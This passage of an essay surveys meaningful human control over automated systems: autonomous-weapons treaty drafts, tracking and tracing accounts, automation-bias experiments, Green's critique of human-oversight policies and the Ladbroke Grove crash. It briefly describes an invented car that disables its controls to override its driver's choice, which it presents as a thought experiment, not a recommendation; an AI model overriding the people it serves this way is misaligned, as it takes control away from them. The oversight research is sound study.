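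The text may also fail to cover the case in Article 36's second premise, in which a person presses a button in response to a computer's indication. It concerns weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, observed that an earlier version would not cover software that suggests targets for people to approve, like the software Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. Sari argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that the final definition is broader. Because it depends on what a combination of components can do, it might include a sensor or an analysis program that could supply data to an autonomous weapon. But a program that only passes suggestions to people, who then fire ordinary weapons, still seems to fall outside it.

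### What the Red Cross wants added

The ICRC supported the July 2026 draft as a basis for negotiation but asked for two additions. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire them.

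The second addition would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects are military targets only while somebody uses them for a military purpose. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers before returning to civilian use. If a commander approves an attack in the morning, the bus may no longer be a military target by the afternoon, but a tank probably still will be. The December draft had confined the weapons to military objects, and the ICRC complained that the restriction was gone by July.

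Both proposals make the commander's task easier. If she has to judge the strikes before the weapon has found its targets, a narrower range of targets leaves her less to foresee. This does not fully answer Sari, because the commander still cannot confirm a target that the weapon has yet to choose, but it makes her earlier judgement less likely to be wrong.

In September, 76 states supported starting negotiations on a legally binding instrument, by Human Rights Watch's count. Austria regretted the late deletions but wanted to negotiate from the remaining text, while Russia wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods of control. According to the United Nations transcript of the chair's presentation, the group recommended that the convention's review conference in November 2026 endorse the text and decide by consensus how to continue the work. The group's mandate was to formulate elements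 of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so its report left open whether any resulting rules would be legally binding.

### Vagueness and proof

Critics have long complained that "meaningful" is vague. Amoroso and Tamburrini, who support the requirement, called it "little more than an empty box" before they tried to define it. Sari reports that delegations in Geneva repeatedly made the same complaint about "context-appropriate".

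Article 36 had answered the charge that "meaningful" is vague in 2016, arguing that "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" and "necessary" would be just as vague until states said what kind of control they required. It said the adjective's main purpose was to mark what states still had to define. It preferred "meaningful" because the word is general, whereas "appropriate", the American choice, depends on the context. It also thought "meaningful" suggested human meaning rather than something administrative.

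This is a fair defence of a phrase for opening negotiations, but a less convincing defence of a legal test, especially after ten more years of talks. The negotiators made much more progress on limits that an inspector could measure, such as how long a weapon runs and over what area, than on specifying the "cognitive clarity" that separates judgement from pressing a button. Sari thinks leaving the concept open may be wise, because a poor definition could mislead the states that have to apply it.

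The December draft also contains no method for verifying that a person judged a case. It calls for states to investigate incidents that may involve violations, but an army could do so without recording what its operators saw before they approved a strike. A traceability requirement might have helped, depending on what states had to record, but it was among the late deletions. Amoroso and Tamburrini regard verification procedures as crucial but do not work them out. They suggest that states might tell one another which weapons they exempt from the default level of control and why. This would disclose a state's policy but not what happened in any particular attack.

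An investigator could still make some use of Article 36's elements. The college's log shows that the operator received one still image and decided twelve seconds after the alert appeared. If she had no other view of the car park and did not know that most alerts were false, she had poor information about both the technology and the context. It would then be hard to argue that she understood the case. With a live picture, a second camera and ten minutes, she could have judged it properly, but the same kind of log would not show whether she had, because she might have spent the time on something else.

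## The view that control belongs to the whole system

In the first two views, a person has control because of her authority or because she has judged the case. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) instead places control in the whole system that produces an action, including the machine, its operators and designers, the rules they follow and their working environment.

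Supporters of this view agree with Article 36 that somebody who presses a button by reflex is not in control, but they reject the claim that a human operator must make a decision shortly before each attack. They think a person can control a system from a distance if the system responds properly to human reasons and somebody understands it and accepts responsibility for it. This is close to the argument that a reliable machine extends its user's will, but the conditions are stricter.

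### Roots in a theory of moral responsibility

The account starts from a theory of moral responsibility that the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza published in 1998. Their theory is a form of compatibilism, which holds that people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have ordinary causes in the brain, upbringing and circumstances. A compatibilist therefore needs a test other than the absence of such causes to tell a responsible person from, say, a drugged one.

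Fischer and Ravizza answer that a responsible person has "guidance control", which has two parts. First, the process behind her action must be moderately responsive to reasons. This means that, in a broad enough range of situations, it would lead her to recognise a strong reason to act differently and to act on it. A man with severe agoraphobia lacks this kind of control if his fear keeps him indoors even when he sees that he ought to go out and help somebody in the street.

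The decision process must also be the person's own, meaning that she accepts that it affects the world and that others may judge her for it. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is responsible for the result because she chose to decide that way, whereas someone acting under brainwashing made no such choice.

Fischer and Ravizza were thinking mainly of a process inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend that process to include the machines through which people act. They turn responsiveness to reasons into a condition called tracking, and ownership into a condition called tracing. A system must meet both conditions to be under meaningful human control.

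### Tracking and tracing

A system meets the tracking condition if it is demonstrably responsive to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many devices separate people from the result. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a television viewer mistakes a repeat of last year's Wimbledon final for the live match and concludes that Federer has won. He does win this year's match too, so her belief is true, but she does not know it, because she would have believed the same thing if he had lost. Tracking also depends on what would happen if things were different. In simplified form:

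- If people had good reason for the system to act, it would act.
- If they had no such reason, it would not.

The system must also respond to the facts, and a run of correct results does not prove that it does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe image software that reliably distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. The software would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

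The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects. The name comes from cases like that of a drunk driver, who is too drunk to control the car when it crashes but whose responsibility traces back to his decision to drink.

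Sometimes knowledge of a system and responsibility for its use end up with different people. A weapon's programmers may know its limits but assume that the commanders will make the moral decisions, while the commanders accept that duty but overestimate what the weapon can do. Nobody then meets both requirements, even if everyone means well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore doubt that existing NATO targeting procedures are enough, because a general can follow every procedure without being able to judge how robust the software is or how well its operators are trained.

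The phrase "in a position to understand" is weak because, like the UN wording of September 2026, it seems to require only that understanding be possible. Elsewhere the two philosophers ask for more, including that people be able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes, and that commanders feel the system's actions are their own. An investigator would have to choose which standard to apply.

A person can have control in this sense and still act wrongly. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, and gets the result she wanted, is clearly to blame because she meets both conditions.

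### Whose reasons count

The reasons a system tracks may be those of designers, policy-makers or legislators rather than the operator's. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) arrange all these reasons by their distance from the action. A driver may steer right to leave the motorway, to get home, to go to bed early, and to do well at work the next day. The intention to steer right is a near, or proximal, reason, and the plan to get home is a more distant, or distal, one. A society's norms and values, some of which lawmakers turn into traffic rules, are more distant still. Distant reasons are usually earlier and more complex, and they take effect through nearer ones.

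Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply this scale to a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on autopilot hit a lorry. The car responded well to the driver's near reasons, since it would have slowed if he had braked in time. But it did not respond to his more distant wish to arrive safely. Its sensors failed to recognise the lorry. It also did not detect that the driver was not ready to take over, so it did not slow down and stop at the roadside. A better automated system would have served that wish more reliably, so they conclude that more automation can sometimes mean more human control.

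Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also sketch a design rule under which a system obeys the nearest reason that does not conflict with a more distant one. In one of their invented cases, John wants to drive past a wrecked car without helping. His car disables the steering wheel and pedals, pulls over and tells him to get out and offer help, because the legal duty to rescue is a more distant reason than his plan to go home. At that moment, society's reasons control the car instead of John's. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not recommend this car, and they accept that a different rule could give the driver more freedom.

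### Two alert systems at one college

At the invented college, the operator's near reason for validating an alert is that the object on her screen looks like a gun. The college's more distant reasons are to stop a shooting and to avoid sending armed police after somebody with an umbrella. Suppose she validates all 109 alerts without looking. A person has then approved every message to the police, and the software has responded perfectly to her clicks. But every alert leads to a message whether or not the object is a gun, and about 100 of the 109 messages concern harmless objects. The system therefore does not track the college's reason for having an operator.

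Tracing may also fail. The software company may know how many alerts are false but leave the operator to catch them, while the operator knows this is her job but believes the software is nearly always right.

Now suppose the college also has gas detectors in its chemistry laboratory. When the gas passes a set limit, the system closes the valve, starts the fans and sends an alert without anyone's approval. The laboratory manager chose the limit after testing the detectors with small leaks and with solvents that can cause false readings. She decided that an occasional ruined experiment was acceptable. Every month she checks the sensors and reads the list of shutdowns, and she reconsiders the limit when the laboratory's work changes. She knows she will have to answer for any failure.

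Both conditions hold here. The valve closes when there is a leak and otherwise almost always stays open, and the manager understands the system and her responsibility for it. It helps that a mistaken shutdown does little harm and that the laboratory is a simple environment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly argue that separate lanes could keep a driverless car under control even if it could not deal safely with cyclists.

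An AI agent that handles a person's email is a harder case than a gas valve because it meets far more kinds of situation. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, discuss a research leader whose agent deals with dozens of messages an hour. Approving each one would remove the benefit of having the agent, and looking only at overall patterns would miss much of what mattered to her. They propose that she write a "normative agenda" beforehand, containing rules, values and the conditions under which the agent must refer a message to her, and revise it after inspecting what the agent did. A human secretary would pick up many of her distant reasons through training and conversation, but she cannot count on an AI agent to do so.

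People form some of their reasons only after the work has begun. *What Makes Creation Human?* (Cao, 2026) raises this problem for artists who use generative AI. A system may have learned that an artist used to like blue without responding to her reasons for using blue in this picture. Likewise, the research leader might discover only on reading a journalist's letter that she wants to answer it. Her agenda will help only if it makes the agent pass such letters on to her.

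### Attempts to make the account measurable

Engineers have tried to turn the two conditions into properties that they can design and check. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed four:

1. Designers define the situations in which the system may morally operate, and keep it within them.
2. People and the system have compatible representations of each other and of the situation.
3. People have enough ability and authority to control the outcome.
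4. Every action links to at least one person who is aware of being responsible for it.

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, turned three of these properties into questions for drivers. They recruited 24 people aged 23 to 36, mostly students and researchers at Delft, for a driving simulator with a virtual reality headset and a force-feedback steering wheel. The car kept to 50 km/h on a two-lane road, and participants could only steer. They had to overtake slower traffic with other vehicles coming towards them.

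Each participant drove once with manual steering and eight times with automated steering, four times in each of two modes. In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation both applied force to the wheel continuously. In traded control, the driver took over completely by pushing hard enough, and the automation gradually resumed once the driver had eased off for more than a second. In every automated drive, the car at some point steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and only the driver could prevent a crash.

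The researchers measured reaction times, steering forces and the margin before a collision, among other things. After each drive, participants rated statements about control, understanding and responsibility from 1 to 10. At the end, they wrote answers to open-ended questions.

Under shared control, drivers reacted faster, used less peak force, kept a larger margin from the motorcyclist and intervened more often. Exploratory comparisons also suggested that they felt more in control. But the researchers used different signals in the two modes to identify reactions and interventions, which may account for part of the difference.

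George and colleagues were much less successful at connecting behaviour with experience. They had predicted 15 links between what drivers did and how they felt, and the data confirmed one. The less the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the more the driver felt that the car understood them, even though the car was following a recorded path that did not adapt to anyone. Contrary to another prediction, drivers who reacted more slowly reported more control.

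Ratings of responsibility were high in both modes. George and colleagues suggest that telling people they were responsible was enough to make them feel responsible, even where the system may have limited their ability to act on it. This is worrying for anyone who would use an operator's sense of responsibility as evidence of control. Outsiders may also blame drivers for crashes they could not have prevented.

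The sample was small and uniform, the danger was not real, and the study often used a single question to measure a complicated idea. It also covered only the driver, although the account is about whole systems. George and colleagues present the study mainly as a test of their method, and they say that feeling in control does not prove that the conditions hold.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a 2025 study in which Suryana and colleagues applied tracking and tracing to the experiences of 103 Tesla users. The study found gaps between what drivers expected and what they got, but it did not produce a score. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes a "cascade" model for automated driving that scores tracing by how far each person involved can exert meaningful control. Other researchers use information theory to estimate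 how much a person influences an outcome.

Kwik's *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022) sets out a legal scheme for weapons with five elements: awareness, weaponeering (fitting the weapon to the task), control of the context, predictability and accountability. Awareness comes first because a controller who knows the weapon and the surroundings can choose and restrict its use sensibly, which helps her predict what it will do and makes it fairer to hold her to account. Poor training, too much trust in the machine or ignorance of the surroundings can undermine all of this. Calvert objects that the scheme considers only the operator, although many other people influence a weapon. The scheme may still suit a lawyer looking for an accountable person, but it would be a poor guide to the college, where the software company and the managers shaped most of what the operator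 could do.

### How much, whose reasons, and the absent operator

Tracking comes in degrees, and nobody has said how much is enough. The definition also does not settle what to count. If an operator validates every alert, the system tracks very well when one counts objects, because it still responds correctly to nearly everything that passes the cameras. It tracks very badly when one counts messages to the police, because most of them are wrong.

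Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people must set a reasonable threshold for each purpose. A care robot should respond more readily to signs of distress than a robot in a shop. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio go further and treat tracking and tracing as matters of degree. This works well for an engineer comparing two designs, but a court deciding whether a particular system was under control would still need a threshold from somewhere else.

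The meaning of "relevant reasons" is also open to dispute. Veluwenkamp (2022) points out that a motivating reason, which moves somebody to act, can differ from a normative reason, a fact that counts in favour of acting. The operator may want to call the police because she believes a man has a gun, when he is a surveyor carrying a tripod. A system that tracked her motive would send armed officers to him. Veluwenkamp therefore argues that systems should track normative reasons. But on some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, a fact that gives one person a reason gives everyone the same reason. The operator, the college and the software company would then all have the same reason to leave the surveyor alone, and tracking that reason would not show which of them was responsible.

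Veluwenkamp offers defenders three options. They can reject those moral theories, return to motives and find a new justification for the account, or stop using tracking to assign responsibility and use tracing for that instead. He prefers the last, which fits the gas valve case well. The laboratory manager is responsible because she understood the system and set it up, and it does not matter that everyone else also had a reason to want leaks stopped. People can still disagree about which facts count and how much, such as how many false calls to the police are acceptable for each gun detected. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concede this, but any designer who sets an alarm threshold still has to take a position.

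Another worry is that a well-designed system could excuse an absent operator. If a technician sleeps through a gas alert and the valve closes as planned, the outcome is under human control, though not hers. She may have neglected her job, but the system did not depend on her. The gun alerts do depend on an operator's approval, so that operator's absence is itself a failure of tracking.

Operators also have duties before anything goes wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a pilot should check, or have others check, that the cockpit will allow him to do what he ought to do in an emergency. If he could have checked but did not, that failure can make him responsible for a later collision. Baum and colleagues are stricter about people who delegate work to AI agents. They hold that these people must answer for the results even when they are not at fault, because they could have taken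 precautions earlier. Under that rule, the research leader could not excuse a harmful email by saying that she never saw it, though having to answer for the email would not show that her agenda had given her any control over it.

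## The view that human review often gives false assurance

A fourth view of human control is that people are poor at catching a machine's mistakes, and that the promise of a human check lets organisations use machines they ought to improve or do without. On this view, organisations routinely rely on human checks that nobody has tested. The invented college installed its gun detection system on the understanding that an operator would check each alert. It would be an example if nobody ever tested whether an operator could tell a gun from an umbrella on one still image.

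### Green's survey of 41 policies

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, makes this case in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He gathered 41 documents on people's role when public bodies use algorithms. Twenty-three were laws or bills and eight were policy guidance. The other ten concerned two controversial American tools: scores that help courts predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and a score that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses to screen reports of child neglect and abuse. Green identified each document's central principle and found three across the set.

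| What the policy relies on | Documents | Example | Green's main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on decisions made "solely" by machine | 20 | The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Any token human involvement avoids the limits |
| Human discretion over the decision | 14 | Canada's directive on automated decisions | People tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases |
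| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | Nobody defines it, and its usual ingredients help little or are hard to achieve |

Green did not draw this sample at random, and a quarter of it came from tools he chose because they were controversial, so the counts are a poor guide to how common each kind of rule is. His argument depends more on the next step, comparing what the policies expect of people with published research on how people use algorithms.

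The first group of laws, which ban solely automated decisions, is the weakest because an agency can escape the ban by having a clerk click a button at the end of the process. Many of these laws also let people ask for human review afterwards, but someone who has wrongly lost a benefit has to know about that right and then wait, perhaps for a long time, without the money.

Reviewers who are free to disagree with a machine have real power, but Green found little evidence that they use it well. Police in London trusted facial recognition too much, judging its matches to be correct at three times the true rate. Judges in several American jurisdictions, by contrast, often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which inflated detention rates, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

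Under policies that call for "meaningful" input, reviewers should usually be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information. The judges could already disagree. In some experiments, explanations meant to help people understand the algorithm made them trust wrong recommendations more. In one, this happened even though the explanations had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. Risk scores led judges, law students and laypeople in simulated cases to give more weight to risk and less to other considerations. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it.

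Green draws on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 about the "ironies of automation". An agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to find its mistakes, even though judging somebody else's prediction can be harder than making one.

His second criticism is that these policies legitimize flawed systems. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court worried that COMPAS, a commercial risk score, might be inaccurate and biased. It still allowed judges to use the score in sentencing, provided that they kept their discretion, and it upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction here, since a score can't improve sentencing without changing some sentences. This is a little unfair to the court, which let scores inform sentences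 but not determine them, so a score could presumably change the sentence in a close case. But the court relied on judges to correct the tool's errors without any evidence that they could.

### Who takes the blame

If authorisation is enough, there is always a named person to hold responsible. This is a great practical advantage, but the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish thinks it can also be a defect. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator, though, protects the technology and the organisation behind it, by taking the blame for something they barely controlled.

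Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tanks, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps that the automatic system had started. Headlines blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But the designers had left out the indicator, and the managers had kept the reactor running despite knowing for weeks about a clogged pipe.

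The second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to pilots who were used to monitoring it. One of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the reading became valid again and the warning resumed. Airbus knew that the sensors could ice over and had begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this aircraft. American news coverage focused on the pilots.

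Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. When the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first one, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones to form mainly right after a well-publicised accident. Her cases cannot show how often moral crumple zones form, and she studied public perceptions rather than court judgments.

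Green describes a more recent case in which Detroit police arrested a man because of a plainly wrong facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. But the chief himself had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and he and the vendors had far more say than the detective over whether the police used it.

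In *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019), Ben Wagner calls a process "quasi-automation" if it is automatic in every important respect and a person only rubber-stamps the results. One of his examples is the driver of a partly self-driving car, who needs about ten seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control. Another is the border police officer who receives an algorithm's tip about a passenger. Officers at European Union borders had an average of twelve seconds to decide whether a traveller was legitimate, the same time the college operator took over her alert. Wagner thinks an officer is very unlikely to ignore a tip, though he bases this partly on conversations with people who know the system. His third example is the Facebook moderator, who had a few seconds for each item and saw only the complaints an algorithm had passed on.

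Wagner suggests seven signs of quasi-automation:

- The person has little time.
- She is poorly qualified for the task.
- She would carry heavy liability if the system failed.
- She gets little support, including psychological support for disturbing work.
- She has to adapt to the system more than it adapts to her.
- She lacks relevant information.
- She has no authority to change the result, or hardly ever uses it.

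The third sign reverses the authorisation view, because Wagner treats heavy personal liability as a hint that the organisation put the person there to take the blame. He gives no thresholds for any of the signs. Green would dispute the last sign, because he says that if an algorithm is so poor that reviewers ought to override it regularly, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

Wagner wants the legal safeguards for fully automated decisions to cover quasi-automated ones too. Otherwise a company can avoid the safeguards by adding a person who has no real influence on the decision.

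Some evidence suggests that operators notice when they have no meaningful choice. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on people overseeing a drone that crashed. Participants without a meaningful choice felt they knew less and had contributed less to the crash than participants who had one. By contrast, the drivers in George and colleagues' simulator felt responsible in both steering modes.

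### What people do when the machine is wrong

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, asked people to monitor instruments in a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect, and others had only the instruments. The people without the aid did better at monitoring. People with the aid missed events that it did not flag (omission errors) and followed its wrong advice when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it (commission errors).

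Expertise only partly protects reviewers from wrong machine suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, and made some of the suggestions wrong on purpose. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. A wrong suggestion cut even the most experienced radiologists' accuracy almost in half, although they were looking at the mammograms themselves. The study was small, however, and the share of wrong suggestions was probably much higher than in real hospital use.

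In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a machine or a person. Those who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. People with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew most. An organisation that gives its reviewers a short introduction to AI might therefore make them more trusting of it. The participants were members of the public, though, and trained military staff might behave differently.

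*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a test by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre of whether reviewers prevent discrimination. The researchers first had 528 members of the public add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they chose how much of a loan to repay. They then trained models to predict how well each person would do. A "fair" version used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser degree, Germans.

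Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose whom to hire or lend to from twelve pairs of these applicants. Of these professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair version and 477 had the generic one. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate. Even so, participants were as likely to follow the generic version as the fair one.

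Participants did not follow either version of the AI very closely. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The advice still changed the results. Participants without AI tended to favour women. This tendency disappeared with the fair version, while the generic version led participants to discriminate against women and Italians. Someone checking these reviewers for rubber-stamping would have found plenty of disagreement and might have concluded that human oversight was working.

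Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, because participants departed from the advice partly to suit their own preferences. The experiment also gave them a reason to discriminate, because their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed. Most would have earned more by always following either version than they did by choosing for themselves. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers, participants put their employer's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness, and asked for feedback on their decisions and better guidance on when to override the AI. In January 2025 the Commission's EU Policy Lab concluded from this work that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

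Practice may not teach people to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations. In The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, researchers describe an experiment in which people did not learn to do this, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

### When reviewers caught the errors

The best contrary evidence comes from one of the tools that Green singled out as controversial. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied the Allegheny County hotline, where workers decide which reports of child neglect and abuse to investigate. A technical fault had caused the tool to show wrong risk scores for some families, so the researchers could compare how workers treated wrong and correct scores in real cases. The workers changed their behaviour when the county introduced the tool, so they were not ignoring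 it. But they were less likely to follow a recommendation if the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

A summary of the study in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* adds that, after the tool came into use, a larger share of the reports that workers sent for investigation led to services for the family. This is weaker evidence of good decisions, because a high score might itself make the agency more likely to offer services.

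One likely reason the hotline workers did better than the professionals in the European experiment is that they had independent information, meaning evidence that reaches the reviewer by a route other than the machine. A hotline worker knows what the caller said. Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately gave their participants the same facts about each applicant that the generic model used, so the participants had no extra information to help them detect its mistakes. This cannot be the whole explanation, since the radiologists had the mammograms in front of them and still followed wrong suggestions.

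Awareness of past failures may help too. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making*, looked for "selective adherence", in which people follow an algorithm's advice when it matches their stereotypes. They had found signs of it among ordinary citizens, but not among 1,345 Dutch civil servants, whom they tested shortly after a national scandal over an algorithm that discriminated against families claiming childcare benefits. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made the officials more alert to such bias. If so, the effect could fade as people forget the scandal.

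### Four conditions for effective review

The Allegheny result shows that review does not have to fail, though it is harder to say when review works. Green does not quite claim that review must fail. He writes that people cannot "reliably" do what the policies ask, and he calls how far better design could help "an open empirical question".

Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* applies these four conditions to an approval queue. Someone with the power, knowledge and self-control to reduce a risk still will not do so if she is unwilling to make the effort. The first two conditions often depend on self-control, because a person having a seizure, for example, can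 neither understand the situation nor act on it. How much power or knowledge an overseer needs depends on the setting.

The conditions explain many of the failures quite well. At Three Mile Island, the operators had the power to turn off the pumps but did not know the water level. Wagner's border officers may lack the power to ignore a tip. In the European experiment, the pay scheme gave participants a reason to put profit ahead of fairness, which is a problem of intentions. An organisation can influence intentions to some extent, and *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) recommends making the reviewer's job more motivating and satisfying.

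The mammography experiment is harder to reconcile with the definition. The radiologists could see the image and reject the suggestion, and nothing indicates that they were distracted or did not care. By the definition, they should have been effective, but they were usually wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Sterz and colleagues could reply that the suggestion itself interfered with the radiologists' self-control or their understanding of the image. That may be true, but nobody could have seen this by inspecting the reading room beforehand. The researchers could detect the problem because they knew the right answers. The four conditions are therefore useful for diagnosing a failure and rejecting a hopeless design, but an organisation that appears to meet them all still needs to measure how its reviewers perform.

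Whether human review seems to help also depends on what it is compared with. According to In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an overview of the research, when an AI system is better than people at a task, people working with it may do slightly better than people working alone, but they tend to be less accurate than the AI alone. A hospital whose doctors previously worked without AI could call that a success, but one that added doctors to catch the AI's errors would have to call it a failure.

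The evidence therefore supports the more modest version of the fourth view, that review often fails under common conditions, such as when reviewers have too little time, lack independent information, or see a recommendation before forming their own opinion. Review can work, but an organisation has no good reason to assume that its own reviewers will do better.

### Who should have to prove that review works

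Green would therefore presume that human oversight is ineffective until the agency that wants to rely on it shows otherwise. He calls this two-stage approach "institutional oversight".

In the first stage, the agency writes a report justifying the algorithm. It must first ask whether such a tool should be used at all. Green would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, however accurate the tool or careful the reviewer. The agency then considers how much individual discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm could mostly run by itself where little discretion is needed, but the agency should not use an untrustworthy one for decisions that require a lot. In between, people and algorithms might work together, but only if experiments show that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests testing laypeople first, because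 it is quick and cheap, and then the staff who would use the tool. The agency would keep monitoring those staff afterwards.

In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report, and the agency cannot use the algorithm without approval. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already required city departments to get the council's consent for surveillance technology.

The scheme would make it harder for leaders to blame a detective or a clerk, because the leaders would have signed a document saying that the check would work. One difficulty is that people disagree about which hiring outcome is fair, whereas laboratory researchers know which recommendations are wrong because they planted them. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that without an agreed right answer, it is hard to show that a machine has biased a reviewer. Another difficulty is that a laboratory test might have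 missed what happened in Allegheny, where the workers were dealing with real families.

Green's presumption also favors one side. It leaves decisions with people when the evidence is missing, though nobody has had to prove that unaided judges or caseworkers decide well. Some of the research he cites found that algorithms predict more accurately and fairly than public servants do. Green rightly replies that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still look for other reforms, but that does little for a defendant whom a judge wrongly detains in the meantime.

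Another objection is that human review has purposes other than catching errors. A person may want another human being to consider her case as a matter of dignity, even if the answer is no more accurate, though a token reviewer who never looks at the file provides neither dignity nor accuracy. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adams-Prassl (2026) considers both purposes and concludes that the right in the GDPR has failed on all counts. He wants the law to support human agency in other ways, either alongside a person in the loop or instead of one.

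The college's problem is simpler, because an object is either a gun or it isn't. Under Green's rule, the college would have to show before installing the system that its operators could reject most of the hundred or so false alarms without also cancelling the nine real ones, given one still image and a few seconds. If they could not, the college would have to give them more to look at, find better software, or not install the system.

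## Does acknowledging an alert show that a person took it in?

An organisation can have a log showing that somebody acknowledged every alert without ever having tested its reviewers. For decades, British train drivers have pressed a button to acknowledge warnings, and recorders on their trains can time each press. On 5 October 1999, a driver leaving Paddington station in London acknowledged three warnings in a row, passed a red signal and hit an oncoming express at Ladbroke Grove. The crash killed 31 people, including both drivers, and injured more than 400.

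### The three warnings

The train had an Automatic Warning System (AWS), which alerts the driver to the signal ahead. About 200 yards before a signal, the train passes over a magnet between the rails. If the signal is green, a chime sounds and the driver doesn't have to do anything. If it shows anything else, a horn sounds, and the brakes come on unless the driver presses a button within six seconds. Pressing the button acknowledges the warning and silences the horn, but it also removes the protection of automatic braking. A disc on the driver's desk then shows black and yellow instead of black, to remind the driver that the last warning was a horn.

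The signals on this line had four settings. Green meant that the next three sections of track were clear, and double yellow meant that two were. Single yellow meant that only one was clear, so the next signal was likely to be red, which meant stop. Stanton and Walker, in *Exploring the Psychological Factors involved in the Ladbroke Grove Rail Accident*, followed the journey through data from the train's recorder and the signalling centre:

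| Signal | Setting | Warning in the cab | Time to press the button | What the driver did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SN17 | Green | None fitted | – | Sped up to 34 mph |
| SN43 | Green | Chime | No press needed | Sped up to 44 mph |
| SN63 | Double yellow | Horn | 1.15 seconds | Shut off power and braked lightly for about seven seconds |
| SN87 | Single yellow | Horn | 0.65 seconds | Coasted for about 30 seconds |
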